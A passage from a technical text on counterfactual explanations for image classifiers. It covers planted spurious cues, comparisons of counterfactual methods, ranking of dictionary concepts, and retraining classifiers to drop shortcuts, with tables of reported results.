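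Those experiments measured attribution scores, but Boreiko and colleagues' later results show that the classifier's training also affects edits. These results use FID, which measures realism rather than sparsity. On the network trained only against L2 changes, L2 edits had a slightly better average FID than L1.5 edits. After one more pass through the training data with L1 changes, L1.5 edits scored 16.3 and L2 edits 19.0, where lower is better.

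### Planting a cue

Researchers usually don't know which features a classifier uses, so they can't check an explanation directly. To test explanations, they train a classifier on data in which an irrelevant cue nearly always accompanies one class. A good explanation should then reveal that the classifier relies on that cue.

Delzer and Bender's 2026 study used five image collections. In one, the opacity of an added watermark is correlated with smiling. In another, the person's sex is correlated with blond hair, and in a third, a colour cast from the hospital's equipment is correlated with cancer. One version of each collection has 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the cue agrees with the class in 98% of the 1,000.

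A classifier that used only the cue would be right on about 98% of the validation images, because the cue is misleading in only four of the 200. On test data with equal numbers of every combination of cue and class, it would be right half the time. Ordinary validation therefore can't expose the classifier's reliance on the cue, and Delzer and Bender conclude that such small groups make the choice of model and settings unreliable.

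One of their collections already contains a misleading cue, so they did not need to plant one. It consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier has to sort into early and growing stages. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A rule based only on size would be right for 82% of the images.

Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual "true" if it changes the feature that defines the class, such as the mouth, and "false" if it changes only a cue, such as a watermark. A false counterfactual is a failure of the classifier, not of the explanation, because the classifier changes its decision even though the person's expression stays the same.

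### Do edits change the cue that the classifier follows?

The October 2026 comparison measured this on three kinds of classifier. The first classified the brightness of a square in images where the background was usually about as bright as the square. The second was trained to identify blond people, using faces in which hair colour corresponded to sex 98% of the time. The third was trained to detect tumours in tissue images, using data in which the hospital, and with it the staining, always corresponded to the diagnosis.

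The first step is to find images in which the two features disagree and see which one the classifier usually follows. The measure then compares how often the classifier follows that feature with how often edits change it more than the other. If the classifier follows the background in 80% of these images but edits mainly change the background in only 40%, the score is 50. The best score is 100, and edits that change the feature the classifier usually follows too often also lower the score.

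| Method | Square and background | Hair colour and sex | Tumour and staining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 96.5 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| SCE | 81.5 | 77.9 | 76.4 |
| FastDiME | 55.3 | 33.5 | 42.2 |
| DiME | 31.6 | 48.6 | 43.6 |

Someone relying on DiME or FastDiME could therefore misjudge which feature mattered more. FastDiME's scores varied greatly across its four runs, with a standard deviation of 43.6 on the square images and 33.5 on the faces. On faces, the network that measured the changes again favours DiDAE. The measure also compares overall rates, so a method could score 100 even if many of its edits changed the wrong feature.

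Changing only hair colour or only sex flips the blond-hair classifier's decision about half the time. When the decision doesn't flip, the edited feature may still matter to the classifier but be outweighed by the other feature.

### Ranking thousands of possible cues

In a real audit, unlike in tests with a planted cue, researchers don't know what to look for. The October 2026 paper therefore also tests a search through large dictionaries of concepts, including the public one with 6,144 entries.

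The method first approximates the classifier's output with a weighted sum of concepts, using an L1 penalty to set most weights to zero. It then changes each remaining concept in many images, within the limits of real data. If the approximation predicts a flip in the decision, the method generates the edited image and runs the classifier on it. A flip counts as verified only if the decision changes and a second reading of the image confirms that the concept moved in the intended direction. The method ranks concepts by their number of verified flips.

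The next table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. The last column shows the effect of retraining the classifier not to use the spurious concepts.

| Classifier | Irrelevant cue | Place in the ranking | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number 128 in the picture? | the number 713 (planted) | in the top two, with 128 | 74% → 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | surroundings | below two pairs of animal concepts | 57% → 64% |
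| Fireboat or lifeboat | jet of water (planted) | first | 95.5% → 98.1% |
| Freight or passenger car | railway tracks (not planted) | second | 96.4% → 97.2% |

In the first test, every other concept in a dictionary of about 1,000 scored zero. The fireboat test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers had used the same dictionary concept to select the training photographs, so they knew the dictionary contained the right answer. Even so, retraining helped most on photographs without a jet of water, where a classifier that expected a jet would make mistakes. Accuracy on those photographs rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

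The same test shows why checking the finished image matters. For the jet of water, the approximation predicted 444 flips, but the real classifier changed its decision in 109 cases, and 92 passed the final check. For a concept labelled "hertfordshire", the approximation predicted 309 flips, the second-highest number, but only four passed the final check.

A concept's name can also mislead. In the railway example, "tracks" meant a central view along receding tracks, often with no railway car. The classifier labelled such an empty scene a freight car. Among test photographs with tracks, it misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars, so ordinary test results would not have revealed the shortcut.

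The L1 penalty also affects how many concepts reach the ranking. Bender and colleagues chose the penalty's weight after trying several list lengths. If two concepts usually appear together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, just as it dropped x₂ in the two-cue example. Verification can reject concepts that don't affect the classifier but can't recover one that the penalty has removed.

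### Repairing the classifier

If a counterfactual correctly identifies an irrelevant cue, it should help to train a classifier that no longer uses it. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a teacher, either a person or an unbiased classifier, judges each edit. If an edit changed only the cue, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. For example, a face with a bold watermark but no smile keeps the label "not smiling". Enough such images weaken the link between the watermark and the class.

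Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others and found it the most consistently effective, though Bender also helped develop it, so the comparison isn't independent. The other methods needed labels showing which training images contained the cue, and an automatic tool for finding those labels performed poorly on complex features and very small groups.

The October 2026 paper reports the share of the error that each of the same five methods removed on two classifiers. A negative number means that the classifier got worse.

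| Correction method | Square and background | Crocodile or lizard |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on counterfactuals | 80.1% | 16.3% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the cue (RR-ClArC) | 56.2% | 10.7% |
| Remove the cue's direction (P-ClArC) | 56.2% | −5.0% |
| Give groups with high loss more weight (Group DRO) | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data (DFR) | 2.0% | 0.0% |

These improvements are evidence that the counterfactuals contained useful information about the cue, because the classifier would have learned little from meaningless patterns. But the improvements don't prove that most of the counterfactuals were good explanations. DiME flipped the decision for only 8.0% of the square images when checked with a second classifier, yet retraining on its counterfactuals removed 69.1% of the error. The teacher had filtered the edits, and a simple classifier may need only a few good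 examples.

The results also depend heavily on the experimental setup. The 2025 paper on SCE by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues reported that counterfactuals from DiME removed 9.3% of the error on its version of the square images, while those from FastDiME made the classifier slightly worse. In the 2026 experiments, counterfactuals from FastDiME removed 66.3% of the error. SCE's results varied much less, at 93.4% and 90.6%.

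### Asking for a second explanation

A single sparse edit can reveal only one of several cues that a classifier relies on. A search for several counterfactuals can find more if it forces them to differ from one another. Restarting the search with new random noise may produce the same change again.

To make successive counterfactuals differ, SCE uses a lock like the one in SCE-LITE-HQ. The lock stops the next search from moving in the directions that the first one used, either in the pixels or in the generator's internal representation. In the two-cue example, the first L1 edit is (1, 0), and locking x₁ gives (0, 1.11). Together, the edits reveal both cues and show that the second is nearly as effective as the first, since it needs a change only 11% larger.

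Bender, Herrmann and colleagues measured diversity by subtracting the cosine similarity of two edits from 1 and multiplying by 100. The score is 0 if both edits change the known features in the same proportions, and 100 if they change entirely different features. They then removed parts of SCE one at a time on the square images. The "background changes" score compares how often edits changed the background with how often the classifier's predictions followed the background, and 100 is a perfect match.

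| Version of SCE | Diversity | Background changes | Error removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.5 | 103.9 | 93.4% |
| Without the lock | 7.4 | 90.5 | 89.9% |
| Without the sparsity mechanisms | 6.5 | 25.8 | 68.7% |

Diversity almost disappeared without sparsity, even though the lock was still in place, probably because edits that change both features at once resemble each other, leaving no separate second explanation to find. The fall from 103.9 to 25.8 is more troubling, because removing the sparsity mechanisms made the main cue look minor even though the classifier was the same. Here sparsity made the explanation more accurate, unlike in the two-cue example.

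The lock itself added only 3.5 percentage points to the repair. These images had one irrelevant cue, and the first counterfactual usually changed it, so a second counterfactual was of little use for retraining. A second one could be more useful for a classifier with several irrelevant cues, or for someone who wants to know everything the decision depends on.

SCE also did well with a planted copyright tag that correlated with smiling. Its counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the error, compared with 37.8% for ACE, 8.3% for FastDiME and 3.0% for DiME. With a different type of network, a vision transformer, SCE removed 30.9%, still the most of the four methods.

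In a blond-hair classifier where the researchers had planted no cue, SCE found one counterfactual that changed the hair colour and another that changed features associated with the person's sex. Only the second revealed that the classifier relied on a questionable cue.

A lock guarantees a different edit, but that edit may not reveal a second meaningful cue. For a smiling face, SCE's first counterfactual covered the smile with heavy make-up. Its second left the smile unchanged and drew a black outline around the face. The classifier may respond to such outlines, but the lock may also have pushed the search towards an unnatural pattern. A search over thousands of pixels can nearly always find something else to change. A second explanation deserves more weight if its change is similar in size to the first and also flips the prediction of a separately trained classifier.

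The number of distinct explanations also depends on the coordinates used to measure them. In the 2025 paper, SCE's diversity for blond hair was 75.5, measured over 40 facial attributes. In an October 2026 comparison, measured only by hair colour and sex on a classifier trained to link the two, SCE scored 22.8 and DiDAE scored 71.8.

### Checks on a suspected feature

Before concluding that a classifier relies on a feature, a developer can repeat the search with a different penalty. For a fair comparison, each budget should be just large enough to reach the same probability of the target class. A feature that appears with both L1.5 and L2, as the text-like marks did, is less likely to be an artefact of one norm. If a feature appears only with L2, it may be missing under L1 because changing another cue incurred a slightly smaller penalty.

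As a separate test, the developer could search for counterfactuals once in pixels and once with a dictionary of concepts, then see what the finished images have in common. The choice matters because an edit that looks scattered in pixels may amount to a single change in lighting, and an edit to one named concept may alter the whole scene. A concept missing from the dictionary can't appear in the second search, so its absence there is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on it.

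The third check is to lock the feature changed in the first explanation and search again. If the new counterfactual requires a much larger change or fails on a second classifier, the locked feature probably has no close substitute. If it works about as well, the classifier can use at least two different features to reach the same decision, so removing one from the training data may not correct its behaviour.

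These three checks help separate the classifier's behaviour from the method's settings, but they still rely on edits optimised to change the decision. The last check is to change the suspected feature directly, without using the classifier's gradient. For the white sharks, a developer could paste cages into photographs of reefs and other fish, then try nets or fences with similar contrast to see whether any grid has the same effect.

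Adding cages to other photographs tests whether a cage can cause a false "white shark" prediction, while removing cages from photographs of white sharks tests whether the network can still recognise the animal without them. The fill that replaces the cage would have to be realistic, and applying the same fill to an empty patch of water would show how much of the effect came from the editing.

The apples suggest that the two answers can differ. Pasting the watermark onto photographs of other things made the ordinary ResNet-50 misidentify 19 more of them as "Granny Smith". But only about 7% of the training photographs carry any watermark, and a similar share of the 30 test photographs would be about two. The network recognised 28 of the 30 before any watermarks were added, so it must have recognised most of the apples without a watermark.
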